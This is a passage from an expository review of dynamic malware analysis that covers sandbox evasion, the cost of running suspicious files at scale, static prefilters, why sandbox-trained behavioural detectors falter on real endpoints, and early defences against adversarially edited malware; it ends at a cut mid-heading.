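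Comparing runs on different machines can suggest that a program is evasive, for example if it copies passwords on one and stops immediately on another. But harmless programs also behave differently on different machines, so a difference is only a reason to look more closely. Each extra environment requires another run, and an analysis service has limited capacity.

The number of possible environments doubles with each condition that can be present or absent, such as a particular program or language, so ten conditions give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations. A sandbox operator can try only a few of them, so it helps to know which conditions a suspected malware family checks for. This is hard to know for malware nobody has seen before.

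Repeated runs can show how malware changes over time. In one study that Alrawi and colleagues cite, researchers ran malware for two minutes a day over 33 to 88 days, saving the machine's state after each run and resuming from it the next day. This let them observe the malware for months without occupying a machine the whole time. The method would also be a good way to find malware whose server is only sometimes active, but it is too slow for a detector that must give a verdict the same day.

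Running malware on a physical machine removes the signs of virtualisation. Alrawi and colleagues found that few of the studies they reviewed used physical machines. These machines are harder to deploy in large numbers, and it is harder to record what malware does without a hypervisor or emulator. They also do not help when malware needs a missing program or a server that is no longer running. Physical machines therefore seem most useful as a second check on files that did suspiciously little in a virtual machine.

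Alrawi and colleagues conclude that no "silver bullet" exists. Their results support this, since combining the output of their two sandboxes somewhat improved the identification of malware families, even though one sandbox was much better than the other.

### Following both branches

An analysis system can try to follow a program's different branches, a technique called multi-path exploration, instead of guessing which environment will trigger a behaviour. When the program reaches a condition that depends on something outside it, the system saves the program's state and lets it continue along one branch. Later, the system restores that state, changes the relevant value and follows the other branch.

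Suppose a program deletes files only if a server sends the word "go". In an ordinary run the server is offline, so the program exits. A multi-path system would return to the point where the program checks for the word, make it continue as if the word had arrived, and observe the deletion. This works without the server and without supplying the word in advance. The system can get past an evasive check in the same way.

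The difficulty is the number of paths. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible paths. Running each one separately for two minutes would take about four years. A practical system can take much less time, because paths share their early steps and it needs far fewer of them to run every block once. But real programs have many more than 20 decisions, and some harmful behaviour depends on a combination of them. Küchler and colleagues consider these techniques unsuitable for malware analysis services because of the extra work.

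If the system changes one value but not others that depend on it, the program can also enter a state that could never arise naturally, then crash or do something it would never do on a real computer. Preventing this requires keeping the values consistent, but obfuscation can make it very hard to work out how they are related. Multi-path exploration therefore makes more sense for a few important samples than for every suspicious file.

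### Why passing every run does not prove a program harmless

One run can be enough to show that a program is malicious, because the harmful action is in the trace. The reverse does not hold. Let $p$ be a malicious program and $q$ a harmless one, and suppose that they behave identically in each of the environments $e_1,\dots,e_k$ that a defender tries. Then

$$T(p,e_i)=T(q,e_i)\ \text{ for every } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D(T(p,e_i))=D(T(q,e_i))\ \text{ for every } i.$$

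The same reasoning protected a dynamic detector $D$ against edits to a file, where both programs were malicious, but it is a disadvantage when only one is. However many environments the defender has tried, a malicious program can always be one that acts only in an untried environment.

The defender also cannot try every possible input. If a program's behaviour depends on a single eight-byte reply from a server, there are $2^{64}$ possible replies, and testing a billion per second would take about 585 years. Multi-path exploration avoids trying them one by one, but it would still have to follow every relevant path to its end, and some programs never terminate.

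A clean run makes it less likely that a file is malicious, which is useful to a detector even without proof. How much less likely depends on the run's chance of exposing harmful behaviour. Suppose 100 of 1,000 doubtful files are malicious, and a sandbox triggers harmful behaviour in 90 of them. If the detector recognises all 90 and raises no false alarms, 910 files pass, of which 10 are malicious, so the share of malware falls from 10% to about 1.1%.

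Running the 910 files again in the same sandbox may reveal almost nothing new, because whatever kept the 10 from acting maliciously is probably still there. A different environment that triggers five of them would reduce the share to about 0.55%. But if an attacker can find out what both environments lack, the attacker can write new malware that doesn't act maliciously in either, and the figures from older malware will no longer apply.

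## What does it cost to run every suspicious file?

Every extra run or environment occupies a sandbox for minutes, and a large defender meets millions of new malicious files a day. Microsoft (2025) reported "4.5 million net new malware file blocks every day" for the year to June 2025, presumably counting files it had not blocked before. In the next edition of this annual report, Microsoft (2026) put the figure at 4.7 million.

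### How many sandboxes would it take?

A day has 1,440 minutes, so a sandbox that never stops can run 720 files for two minutes each. Running 4.5 million files would take 6,250 such sandboxes. In general, if $n$ files arrive each day and each needs $r$ runs of $t$ minutes, the number of sandboxes is

$$\frac{n\,t\,r}{1440}.$$

At five minutes per file, the work would take 15,625 sandboxes. With the 2026 figure, the two results rise to about 6,530 and 16,320. Most sandboxes are virtual machines, and one server can host many of them, so a company of Microsoft's size could probably afford this.

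But this calculation assumes that a sandbox spends all its time running files, when it also needs time to restore the machine before each run and process the results afterwards. Bayer, Kirda and Kruegel (2010), in *Improving the Efficiency of Dynamic Malware Analysis*, measured this on a sandbox that stopped programs after four minutes. The average file took 334 seconds in all, at least 94 of them for setup and processing. At that rate, 4.5 million files would need about 17,400 sandboxes instead of 12,500. Today's hardware is faster, but sandboxes still have to do both steps.

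Microsoft's figure also counts files that it had already recognised as malware, which least need a run. The doubtful files matter more, and many of them are harmless. If a defender had to run nine harmless files for each malicious one, the number of sandboxes needed at two minutes per run would grow from 6,250 to 62,500. Running each of the original 4.5 million files in twelve environments would take 75,000 sandboxes. Files also don't arrive evenly through the day, so a defender needs either spare machines for busy hours or a queue.

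Sandboxes were already short of capacity when there was far less malware than today. Bayer and colleagues estimated that 35,000 new malicious files appeared each day, enough to keep about 135 of their sandboxes busy. A year later, Neugschwandtner and colleagues reported in *FORECAST* that their sandbox had to discard tens of thousands of samples a day, even though it ran on many machines.

### The price of a more detailed record

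Severi and colleagues explain that sandboxes usually record only system calls and snapshots of memory because recording more would slow the program too much. Recording calls adds work only when the program makes a monitored call, so it hardly slows a program that mostly calculates but has a greater effect on one that opens thousands of files.

Emulation slows everything the processor does, by 1.4 to 3.7 times in Küchler and colleagues' 2021 coverage study. Adding taint tracking to emulation slows programs much more. In 2007, Yin and colleagues measured an average slowdown of about 20 times for Panorama. TaintDroid's lighter tracking added only 14% overhead in a processor-intensive test on a phone in 2010. These figures come from different machines and programs, so they support only a rough ranking.

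A slow recorder also reduces how much of a program's behaviour a run of fixed length can capture. At a twentieth of normal speed, a program completes six seconds' worth of calculation in two minutes. Completing two minutes' worth would take forty minutes, and 4.5 million files would then need 125,000 sandboxes. With plain emulation, they would need between 8,750 and about 23,100. The real increase would be smaller, because malware spends part of its time waiting for a server or a timer, and emulation does not lengthen those waits.

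Recording a run and analysing a replay later avoids much of this cost. Severi and colleagues replayed all 66,301 of their recordings on a university computing cluster in two days, or eight days with their most demanding analyses added. They estimated that rented Amazon machines could do the work for about 200 dollars at 2018 prices, or 0.3 cents per recording. At that rate, 4.5 million replays would cost about 13,600 dollars. These figures exclude storage and the original runs, which need live sandboxes that most cloud providers are unwilling to host.

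### Storage, upkeep and language models

Severi and colleagues stored only the differences between each run's starting snapshot and a reference copy, which cut storage by about 84% in a test and helped keep each recording to about 20 megabytes. Even so, 4.5 million recordings a day would fill 88 terabytes. A full log of every instruction would take many gigabytes per program. A text report is much smaller, but an analyst cannot later recover from it anything the sandbox did not record.

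Sandboxes also need upkeep. *Sandbox Evaluation Framework* (Miller, Hund and colleagues, 2026) lists security updates, backups and isolation from the company's own network among the things a buyer should check. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body, adopted the current version in September 2026. The framework also gives credit for realistic user files, suitable installed software and regional settings, all of which someone has to keep up to date so that the sandbox still resembles a real computer.

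Using a language model to read the reports adds a charge that grows with their length. Saul and colleagues do not give a price per report, but at an assumed one cent each, reading 4.5 million reports a day would cost $45,000. Trident reduces this cost by using the model only for disputed files. If those made up 5% of the total, the daily bill would be $2,250. Every file Trident checks still needs a sandbox run, and Saul and colleagues expect that a company would use other methods for the easy files.

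### Hold the file or release it?

Delay can be a bigger problem than computing power. Ponte and colleagues (2026) give typical times of hundredths of a second for checking signatures, fractions of a second for a static classifier, and often several seconds for a dynamic one. A full sandbox run can take five minutes or more, according to Saul and colleagues.

A defender can hold the file until the analysis ends. This is tolerable for an email attachment, which can arrive five minutes late without anyone noticing, but much less so for a program the user has just double-clicked. If the defender releases the file immediately, the malware may do its damage before the analysis ends. For example, if a new malicious file reaches one more computer every second and the analysis takes five minutes, the file will reach 300 computers before the defender can block it. The verdict still lets the defender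 protect other computers and identify those that need cleaning, but passwords may already have been stolen.

Miller and colleagues distinguish four types of sandbox by how they trade speed against depth:

| Type of sandbox | Delay | Depth of analysis | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline protection | Very low | Limited | Checking email attachments before delivery |
| Threat triage | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Checking alerts from users' computers |
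| Threat intelligence | Moderate | High | Collecting the addresses of malicious servers |
| Full attack analysis | High | Very high | Investigating evasive malware |

The framework compares products by scoring each one from 0 to 10 on several criteria and weighting the scores by what the buyer needs. Speed gets a high weight for large-scale detection, a medium one for critical infrastructure cut off from the internet, and a low one for triage, threat intelligence and finding previously unknown attacks.

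Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two sandboxes. Suppose a fast sandbox scores 9 for speed, 6 for analysis and 5 for resisting evasion, while a thorough one scores 3, 8 and 9. The framework's worked example uses weights of 10, 5 and 3, which can stand for high, medium and low. For large-scale detection, analysis and speed have high weights and resistance to evasion a medium one, so the fast sandbox scores 175 and the thorough one 155. For previously unknown attacks, analysis and resistance to evasion have high weights and speed a low one, so the thorough sandbox scores 179 and the fast one 137.

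The framework offers a sensible way to choose a product, but it doesn't show whether holding files is worth the delay. It describes delay in words rather than seconds and doesn't estimate the harm from releasing a file too early. Its contributors work for security companies, including the sandbox maker VMRay, so they have an interest in which products it favours.

### Avoiding the same run twice

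The simplest way to save computing time is to skip any file the sandbox has already run, which it recognises by hash. But many malware authors produce a slightly different file, with a different hash, for each victim. Bayer and colleagues therefore looked for repeated behaviour. Their system runs a file for 60 seconds and lists its distinct actions, such as creating a particular file. It then looks for an earlier program that did nearly the same things in its first 60 seconds. If it finds one, it stops the run and returns the earlier program's full report.

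For two sets of actions $A$ and $B$, the system measures the difference as

$$1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

the share of all the actions that only one of the two programs performed. Suppose each program performed 50 actions and they have 48 in common. Together they performed 52 different actions, so the difference is $1-48/52$, or about 0.08. This is below the limit of 0.12, and the run stops. With 46 actions in common, the difference would be about 0.15 and the run would continue. The limit can't be zero, because two runs of the same file often differ a little. A fast search method meant that the system had to compare each new program with only about 1.3 earlier ones on average.

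In a test on 10,922 files, the system would have stopped 2,747 runs early, about a quarter of them. This would have saved 190.8 hours, or about 19% of the total time, since each stopped run still took 84 seconds including setup. Checking after 45 seconds would have saved 227.2 hours, but the matches would have been less reliable.

Bayer and colleagues let every program run to the end so that they could check the decisions. After four minutes, about 90% of the matched pairs still differed by less than 0.3, as two runs of the same malware can. For the other 10% or so, the borrowed report might have been misleading. They also acknowledge that an attacker could write two programs that behave alike until the check and differently afterwards.

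This method applies the main argument for dynamic analysis, because it recognises a changed file by its unchanged behaviour. Other systems avoid more runs by spotting near-duplicates without running them at all. According to Neugschwandtner and colleagues, such methods can reduce the number of files to run by a factor of more than sixteen, but near-identical files may contact different servers, so skipping them can lose useful information. Their own system uses static features to predict how each file will behave, then runs the files likely to reveal the most. In tests on over 600,000 samples, it found up to 137% more potential control servers than choosing files at random, and 54% more than choosing files to be as varied as possible. This is useful for compiling a blocklist, but a detector that has to give a verdict on every file still needs a way to judge the ones it did not run.

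A defender can also run every file once and analyse only a few in more depth. To find malware that runs in the kernel, Severi and colleagues first used a lightweight check on all 66,301 recordings to find runs that had executed unfamiliar kernel code. They found 574, and closer examination showed that the code was malicious in 503 of them.

### Files that never run

The largest savings come from letting a static classifier decide which files to run. Ponte and colleagues describe a rule with two thresholds. If $s(p)$ is the static score of program $p$, and $a$ and $b$ are the lower and upper thresholds, the verdict is

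$$V(p)=\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & \text{if } s(p)<a,\\ D(T(p,e)) & \text{if } a\le s(p)\le b,\\ \text{malicious} & \text{if } s(p)>b.\end{cases}$$

Only files in the middle group produce a trace $T(p,e)$ for the dynamic detector $D$ to classify. Suppose a company receives a million files in a day and 20,000 fall in this group. At two minutes per file, it needs 28 sandboxes instead of the 1,389 needed to run all million.

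Suppose that $a$ is 0.1, $b$ is 0.9 and a malicious program scores 0.6. The system runs it, and the dynamic detector recognises it. The attacker then makes a behaviour-preserving edit that lowers the score to 0.05. The edited program would produce the same trace if run, but the system labels it harmless without running it, so even a perfect dynamic detector would not help. The versions of Ponte and colleagues' system that skipped the most files showed this weakness. The researchers also point out that using the same filter to reduce training leaves the later stages with less data, which weakens them further.

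*SLIFER*, by Ponte and colleagues, uses the opposite rule. If any static stage flags a file, the system labels it malicious without running it. If every static stage passes the file, it goes to the emulator. An edit that fools the static classifiers therefore only sends the file to the dynamic detector, as the argument for dynamic analysis requires. But nearly all harmless files pass the static stages too, so most of the files the system runs are harmless. For the company above, it would have to run almost all of the million files. *SLIFER*'s emulator makes this practical. If no stage can analyse a file, the system labels it harmless, because flagging such files would cause too many false alarms.

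Attackers can also increase the defender's workload. Neugschwandtner and colleagues note that malware authors can easily generate more variants to overload a sandbox. In the 2026 study by Ponte and colleagues, the edited files evaded some of the system's detectors and slowed its responses. When an edit stops a file from matching a signature, the defender may have to run the file, which takes much longer than the hundredths of a second needed for a signature check.

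As a compromise, a defender could run a small random sample of the files that the static classifier clears. If the defender ran 1% of them and an attacker sent the same edited file to 500 customers, the chance of running at least one copy would be $1-0.99^{500}$, or about 99%. The defender could then block that file everywhere. If every customer received a different version, though, catching one would not by itself identify the others. Those files would first run on the customers' computers, where only behavioural monitoring could still stop them.

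## Do detectors trained in sandboxes work on people's computers?

Behavioural monitoring on an endpoint classifies a program by what it does on that particular computer. Researchers usually train behavioural classifiers on sandbox traces, because anyone with a sandbox can produce them in bulk. Endpoint traces are much harder to get, since only a company with many customers, and their permission, can record them at scale. A detector may therefore be trained on sandbox traces but used on endpoint traces. Kaya and colleagues found that classifiers that caught about 95% of malware in a sandbox caught about 17% on people's own computers.

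### A million traces from real computers

A commercial antivirus company's software recorded the endpoint traces between January and July 2018 on Windows computers in over 100 countries. Users started the programs themselves and interacted with them normally. The software recorded only programs that the company's earlier checks had failed to classify. Kaya and colleagues later looked these programs up on VirusTotal and labelled a program malicious if more than five antivirus products flagged it. This gave them about a million traces from some 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs.

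They also needed sandbox traces of the same age. They could not make new ones, because old malware often behaves differently once its servers have gone offline. They downloaded reports that two commercial sandboxes, Tencent's and VirusTotal's, had produced within six months of each program's first appearance. The reports covered about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs. The researchers kept only the event types that all the sources had recorded, such as creating a file, a registry key or a process. They trained on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested on later ones.

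The researchers compared three classifiers. Two followed the designs of Neurlux and Nebula, the neural networks described earlier. The third and simplest used counts of pairs of neighbouring words in the trace, and it did best on endpoints. The table gives its detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because many programs had run on several computers, they picked one endpoint trace per program at random, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

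| Trained on | Tested on | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent sandbox | Tencent sandbox | 95.0% |
| Tencent sandbox | VirusTotal sandbox | 70.4% |
| Tencent sandbox | Endpoints | 16.7% |
| Both sandboxes | Endpoints | 17.5% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49.5% |
| Sandboxes, with improvements | Endpoints | 21.6% |
| Endpoints, with improvements | Endpoints | 51.8% |

The endpoint test set contained about 400 malicious and 8,100 harmless programs, so a 1% false-positive rate means 81 false alarms. At that rate, the classifier trained in the Tencent sandbox would correctly flag about 67 malicious programs, and the one trained on endpoints would flag about 198.

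Even these rates are too optimistic. The researchers trained many versions of each classifier with different settings and averaged the 20 that did best on the test data, because they had too little endpoint malware to set some aside for choosing between versions. A company with only Tencent's traces would have to choose the versions that did best in that sandbox, and those caught 11.2% of the malware on endpoints. Choosing by performance in the other sandbox raised this to 13.9%, so a second sandbox helps somewhat even if it is used only for this choice.

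Detectors trained on endpoint data also do worse on sandbox data. On the public leaderboard that Kaya and colleagues run, their endpoint-trained classifier caught 9.0% of the malware in the Tencent sandbox and 20.9% in VirusTotal's.

Concept drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as malware changes, cannot explain a loss that appears as soon as a detector moves from a sandbox to endpoints. Kaya and colleagues tried a standard remedy for drift anyway, which lets a classifier reject traces that look unlike its training data. When they set it to reject 10% of traces from its own sandbox, it rejected 53% of the endpoint traces from malware and 39% of those from harmless programs. Concept drift mostly affects malware, but here many traces from harmless programs also looked unlike the training data. A stricter setting rejected about two thirds of the malware traces, and the classifier still detected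 only 25.6% of the rest.

### Harder files and doubtful labels

Part of the loss has nothing to do with where a program runs, because the earlier checks leave the behavioural detector with the harder files. To measure this, Kaya and colleagues stayed in the Tencent sandbox but redrew the test set so that each malware family was as common as it was on endpoints. The detection rate fell from 93.2% to 63.2%. (The starting figure is slightly below 95% because these were the versions that did best on endpoints.)

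Much of the difficulty came from malware that antivirus products flag without placing it in a known family. It made up 23.8% of the malware on endpoints but 4.8% of the malware in the sandbox collection. Even in the sandbox, the classifier caught 38.4% of it, compared with 95.6% of other malware.

The redrawn test still used the original harmless programs, but harmless programs on endpoints are also harder to classify. Microsoft was their most common publisher, although earlier checks should recognise its software. Nearly all of the Microsoft files were Windows Defender updates, which make sensitive changes to the system much as malware does. The endpoint-trained classifier gave them an average score of 37%, about two and a half times the average for harmless programs. The sandbox test set contained only two such files, so the 30-point drop may understate the effect of harder files.

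Harder files also have less reliable labels. Six of the 19 training programs from Roblox, a game platform, were labelled malware because more than five antivirus products had flagged them, but none of the 29 Roblox programs in the test set were. The classifier had learned to associate Roblox with malware, and gave its test programs an average score of 40%.

Kaya and colleagues tried to soften such mistakes by replacing the yes-or-no label with a number between 0 and 1. If $d$ antivirus products flag a program, its label becomes

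$$y=\min\left(\left(\frac{d}{20}\right)^{0.75},\,1\right).$$

A program that six products flag gets a label of about 0.41 instead of 1, so the classifier is penalized less for giving it a low probability of being malicious. These labels raised the detection rate from 49.5% to 50.6% for the pair-counting classifier and from 43.5% to 49.2% for the Neurlux design.

The overall effect of wrong labels is unclear. The researchers found that old and new labels agreed for 97% of the endpoint training programs and concluded that the effect was minimal. But the other 3% of about 17,000 programs is some 510, and the training set contained only about 500 malicious programs. If many of the disagreements concerned the malicious ones, the effect could be considerable. Borderline programs, flagged by at least one but fewer than 20 products, made up 27.7% of the endpoint test set. Leaving them out raised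 the endpoint-trained classifier's detection rate from 49.5% to 66.9%. That gain may come partly from removing hard cases and partly from removing wrong labels, and the test cannot separate the two.

### One program on many computers

The same program can also behave differently on different computers. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studied this in the larger collection that the endpoint traces came from. The collection holds 7.6 million traces from 5.4 million computers, and every program in it had run on at least ten computers.

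They counted the actions in each trace of a program and measured the spread of the middle half of those counts. For example, if a quarter of a program's traces contain fewer than 100 actions and a quarter contain more than 159, the spread is 59. The median spread was 59 for malware, which is large given that the average trace had about 150 actions, and 8 for harmless programs.

The worm Ramnit shows how this happens. When it lacks administrator rights on a vulnerable Windows 7 machine, it tries to gain them and creates many mutexes in the process, which are markers that programs use to coordinate access to shared resources. On other machines it either already has those rights or can't gain them this way, so it doesn't create these mutexes. An analyst who ran Ramnit only on Windows 7 might write a rule that looks for them, and the rule would miss most other infections.

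Names vary as well as counts. Avllazagaj and colleagues found that the typical program, harmless or not, had no complete file name or registry entry that appeared on every computer that ran it. When harmless programs ran again on the same computer weeks later, they mostly reused their old names, but at least half of the malware did not reuse its file names.

Malware behaves consistently enough across computers for detection rules to work if the analyst observes it on several machines. File names from one computer matched 82% of a malicious program's other runs on average. Names from three computers matched about 90%, and further machines added little. Folder paths needed about seven machines. Avllazagaj and colleagues recommend running malware on three to seven differently configured virtual machines and running it again about three weeks later. However, their figures come from real computers,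 and sandboxes may differ from one another much less.

Kaya and colleagues found this when they compared traces by compressing them together, which gives a distance near 0 for almost identical traces and near 1 for traces with almost nothing in common. Traces of the ransomware WannaCry were 0.16 apart on average within the Tencent sandbox, 0.44 apart between endpoints, and 0.67 apart between the sandbox and endpoints. For programs from the browser maker Opera, the distances were 0.05, 0.69 and 0.70. A classifier trained in the sandbox gets many nearly identical traces, so it can't learn from them which details will change elsewhere. This probably also explains why training on both sandboxes together added less than one point.

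The sandbox-trained classifier gave lower scores to traces of Emotet, a banking trojan, that were further from Emotet's sandbox traces. The average score was 90% at a distance of 0.60 and 60% at a distance of 0.75.

The same problem affects harmless programs. Roblox's launcher either downloads game files or starts the game, depending on what the user clicks. In VirusTotal's sandbox, it downloaded files. In Tencent's, it wrote a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet access. Neither sandbox recorded the launcher's main purpose, starting a game.

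Training on endpoints exposes a classifier to this variety. With one trace per training program, it caught 43.0% of the malware, and with four it caught 49.5%. Sixteen traces raised this only to 49.9%, so traces of the same program from more computers soon add little.

### What a classifier learns about the sandbox

A sandbox also adds its own patterns to the traces. The traces of 9% of the Tencent training samples mentioned SogouExplorer, a Chinese web browser, and all of those samples were malware. Kaya and colleagues believe Tencent had installed the browser to make the sandbox resemble a Chinese user's computer, and that viruses then infected it. VirusTotal's sandbox had the same problem with Spotify and the programming language Python. The researchers found over 100 such features.

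On endpoints, SogouExplorer appeared for 0.2% of the programs, none of them malicious. The virus would infect something else there, so having learned the browser's name would not help a classifier detect it. Altering another program's file is suspicious, but the classifier wrongly tied that behaviour to the browser's name.

Following the advice to fill a sandbox with ordinary software can mislead a detector. If every training run uses the same installed programs, the detector can learn to treat their names as signs of malware.

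The length of a trace can mislead a classifier too. Very short traces in the Tencent sandbox came mostly from malware, which Kaya and colleagues attribute to evasive malware's tendency to stop early under analysis. The classifier learned to give these traces high scores. On endpoints, about a fifth of traces contain fewer than ten actions, and they are no more likely than longer ones to come from malware. The classifier detected 15% of the malware among these short traces, compared with 20% among all endpoint traces.

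The researchers examined whether evasion was linked to detection rates, using 30 malware families that appeared both in the sandbox and on endpoints. They treated nine families as probably evasive because these performed fewer registry actions in the sandbox than on endpoints. In the sandbox, the sandbox-trained classifier caught 89.8% of the probably evasive malware and 83.0% of the rest. The probably evasive malware was thus easier to detect there, apparently because it did so little. On endpoints, the classifier caught 20.4% of the probably evasive malware and 23.3% of the rest, but that test included only 49 probably evasive programs, so the difference amounts to one or two programs. The sandbox result is much more reliable because each group had about 2,900 programs.

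Trident's rules had the opposite problem with short reports, because a rule needs some recorded behaviour to match. A trained classifier can score better on the same reports, but for a reason that does not hold outside the sandbox.

### Training for the same answer

If a clue appears in one environment and not in another, a classifier that has to treat both traces of a program alike should learn to ignore it. Kaya and colleagues built this idea into training. Their classifier has an encoder, which turns a trace into a list of numbers, and a second part that turns the list into a score. Ordinary training adjusts both parts to reduce errors on the labels. The researchers added a reward for giving similar lists to two traces $x$ and $x'$ of the same program:

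$$L=L_{\text{labels}}-\frac{\alpha}{|P|}\sum_{(x,x')\in P}\cos\big(E(x),E(x')\big).$$

Here $L$ is the quantity that training minimizes, $E$ is the encoder and $P$ is the set of pairs. The cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8), and 0 when they are at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3). The number $\alpha$ sets how much agreement counts relative to correct labels. Sandbox training used about 15,000 pairs, each containing one program's traces from the two sandboxes. For endpoint training, the pairs came from different computers.

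Suppose a virus infects SogouExplorer in one sandbox and Spotify in the other. An encoder gets more of the reward if it records only that the virus altered another program, because its lists for the two sandboxes are then more similar than if it recorded the programs' names.

The method made the encoder's output less specific to a sandbox. Before the change, a separate classifier using that output correctly identified which of the two sandboxes a trace came from 94% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 74% of the time, which is still well above guessing. On endpoints, the scores for different traces of the same harmless program also became much more consistent, but the scores for malware did not.

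The gains in detection were small. The sandbox-trained classifier went from detecting 20.0% of the 400 malicious programs to 21.6%, or about six more, and the endpoint-trained one from 50.6% to 51.8%. A larger $\alpha$ made the sandbox-trained classifier worse again. Kaya and colleagues suspect that some differences between environments are worth keeping, for instance when a malware family evades one sandbox but not the other.

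Most of the sandbox-trained classifier's improvement, from 16.7% to 20.0%, came from a simpler change, redrawing the sandbox training set to match the mix of malware families in the endpoint training data. Giving every family equal weight had reduced the rate to 15.9%, so the method needs some knowledge of which malware reaches people's computers. The researchers suggest that a defender could get this from published threat reports.

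The improved classifier works better on real computers but did worse on the usual sandbox test. According to the leaderboard of Kaya and colleagues, its detection rate in the Tencent sandbox was 69.0%, down from 93.2%. A researcher with only that sandbox's data would have rejected the improved version.

### Old data, one vendor and whole products

The endpoint data are from 2018, and over half of the computers in the larger collection ran Windows 7, so the exact rates may well be different today. The causes are less likely to have disappeared, because sandboxes still have their own installed software and programs still behave differently on different machines. Newer methods also rely on sandbox data. Saul and colleagues trained and tested Trident on sandbox reports, some of them from Tencent and VirusTotal. Their filter discards any rule that flags a harmless program, but it would not remove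 a rule about SogouExplorer if only malware touches that browser in the sandbox. A language model may be less likely to write such a rule, but this is a guess without an endpoint test.

The endpoint data is small as well as old. The endpoint classifier learned from only about 500 malicious programs, far fewer than a large vendor could collect. In a separate experiment, Kaya and colleagues trained it on a quarter, half and all of the endpoint data and got detection rates of 35%, 41% and 46%. They doubt that more data would close the gap. Three results are too few to extrapolate with confidence, but if each doubling of the data added another five percentage points, reaching 95% would take about a thousand times as much.

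All of this malware had already got past one company's defences, so the sample is unrepresentative of malware in general, but it is the right sample for judging a last line of defence. Another company's earlier checks would let different files through. When earlier checks stop most malware, the last stage's detection rate has much less effect on the rate for the whole system. Suppose 1,000 malicious files arrive and earlier checks stop 950. A behavioural detector that catches 17% of the other 50 stops about 8 of them, one that catches 49% stops about 25, and one that catches 95% stops about 47. The whole system stops between 95.8% and 99.7% of the malware, so a good overall score doesn't show that the last stage is effective.

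The study tested research classifiers, whereas commercial products combine many methods. In AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), 16 products each stopped 96% to 100% of 1,000 malware samples, with behavioural detection and cloud services available, and 95.5% to 100% of 200 live web attacks. Elastic, the only product that stopped everything in both tests, also had one of the highest levels of false alarms on non-business software. These scores cover all stages of protection together, so they do not contradict the endpoint study.

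AVLab's *Recent Results in March 2026* (2026) separates malware that a product stopped before launch from malware it stopped while running. Microsoft Defender Business stopped all but one of 421 cases before launch, so the test gives almost no evidence about its behavioural stage. Surfshark One let 123 start and stopped 121 of them (98%), far above the endpoint-trained classifier's 49.5%. This is the best evidence here that a product can do well after launch. But the malware had not first got past that vendor's defences in ordinary use, and the product may have used evidence other than behaviour to stop it. AV-Comparatives cautions in its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) that a perfect score applies only to the widespread samples used in the test.

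Commercial detectors do much worse on harder files. *Beyond the Hype* (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2020) tested four of them on 2,554 malicious files, including newly written malware and files that work as more than one file type. One of the four ran files in a sandbox and passed the results to a machine-learning classifier. Each detector caught between 34% and 55% of the malware, with very few false alarms, and 37% escaped all four. Bridges and colleagues suspect that testing laboratories report near-perfect scores because their tests are too easy. The paper's own test was deliberately hard and left out products that consult a cloud service, so its rates are probably lower than a current product would achieve in ordinary use.

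The classifiers in the endpoint study read each trace to the end, by which time ransomware may have encrypted the user's files. A detector that has to intervene earlier sees less of the trace, so Kaya and colleagues regard their detection rates as an upper limit for stopping malware in time.

Kaya and colleagues cannot share the endpoint traces, but they offer to run other researchers' detectors on them and publish the results. Their leaderboard lists six classifiers, all their own entries from March 2025.

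## Can detectors be hardened against deliberate changes to files or behaviour?

A program's trace varies between computers, and an attacker can also change it deliberately. A dynamic detector is guaranteed to treat an edited file like the original only if both produce the same trace, so an attacker who changes what the program does removes that guarantee.

In the earlier example, the attacker added 10 display calls that never ran, so a detector that flags traces made up mostly of network calls still caught the app. If those calls run, the trace contains 8 network calls and 12 display calls, so the detector passes the app, which still sends the same data to the same server.

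### Adding is easier than removing

Some changes to behaviour are much harder for an attacker to make than others. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) judged how easily an attacker could alter each of 13 kinds of evidence about a program, some from its file and some from a sandbox run. Adding a file access is easy. Removing one is harder, because malware usually accesses a file for a reason and may stop working if it doesn't. Names and addresses are easy to change, because malware can contact a different server or rename the marker that stops a second copy of itself from starting.

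This supports the view that core malicious actions are harder to change than file structure. Ransomware has to rewrite its victim's files, whereas an attacker can freely alter unused parts of a program's header. But some core actions have substitutes. Stokes and colleagues give the example of malware that stores data in a file or in memory instead of the registry. An attacker also may not need to change the core actions if harmless additions are enough to change the verdict. In sandbox tests reported in *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024), working programs misled behavioural classifiers with a success rate of up to 99%, and 89% of the altered programs kept their original behaviour.

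### Early defences

In 2017, Stokes and colleagues compared three defences for neural networks that classify programs from emulator logs. They used 2.37 million files and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the classifier. Rewriting that much malware was impossible, so they altered the features computed from the logs, one at a time, and assumed that an attacker could write a program that produced the altered features.

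The best defence was an ensemble of three or five networks that decide by majority vote, because an attacker has to fool most of them at once. It also takes more computing power. Distillation came second. It trains a network on another network's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. If the first network's outputs for "malicious" and "harmless" are $z_1$ and $z_2$, its probability of malware is

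$$\frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_1/T}+e^{z_2/T}},$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. With outputs of 4 and 0, the probability is 98% at a temperature of 1 and 60% at a temperature of 10. Training on these less extreme labels should make the new network's score change more gradually, so that each altered feature has less effect. The third defence, weight decay, discourages large weights in the network for the same reason, but it helped little. None of the three made the classifier much less accurate on unaltered files.

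Removing signs of malware fooled the classifiers more often than adding signs of harmlessness did. This helps defenders, because removal is also harder in a real program. But these results are now mainly of historical interest. Incer and colleagues wrote a year later that many published defences, including ensembles, had been evaluated only on images and against weak attacks, and failed against strong ones.

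### Filtering out unrelated actions

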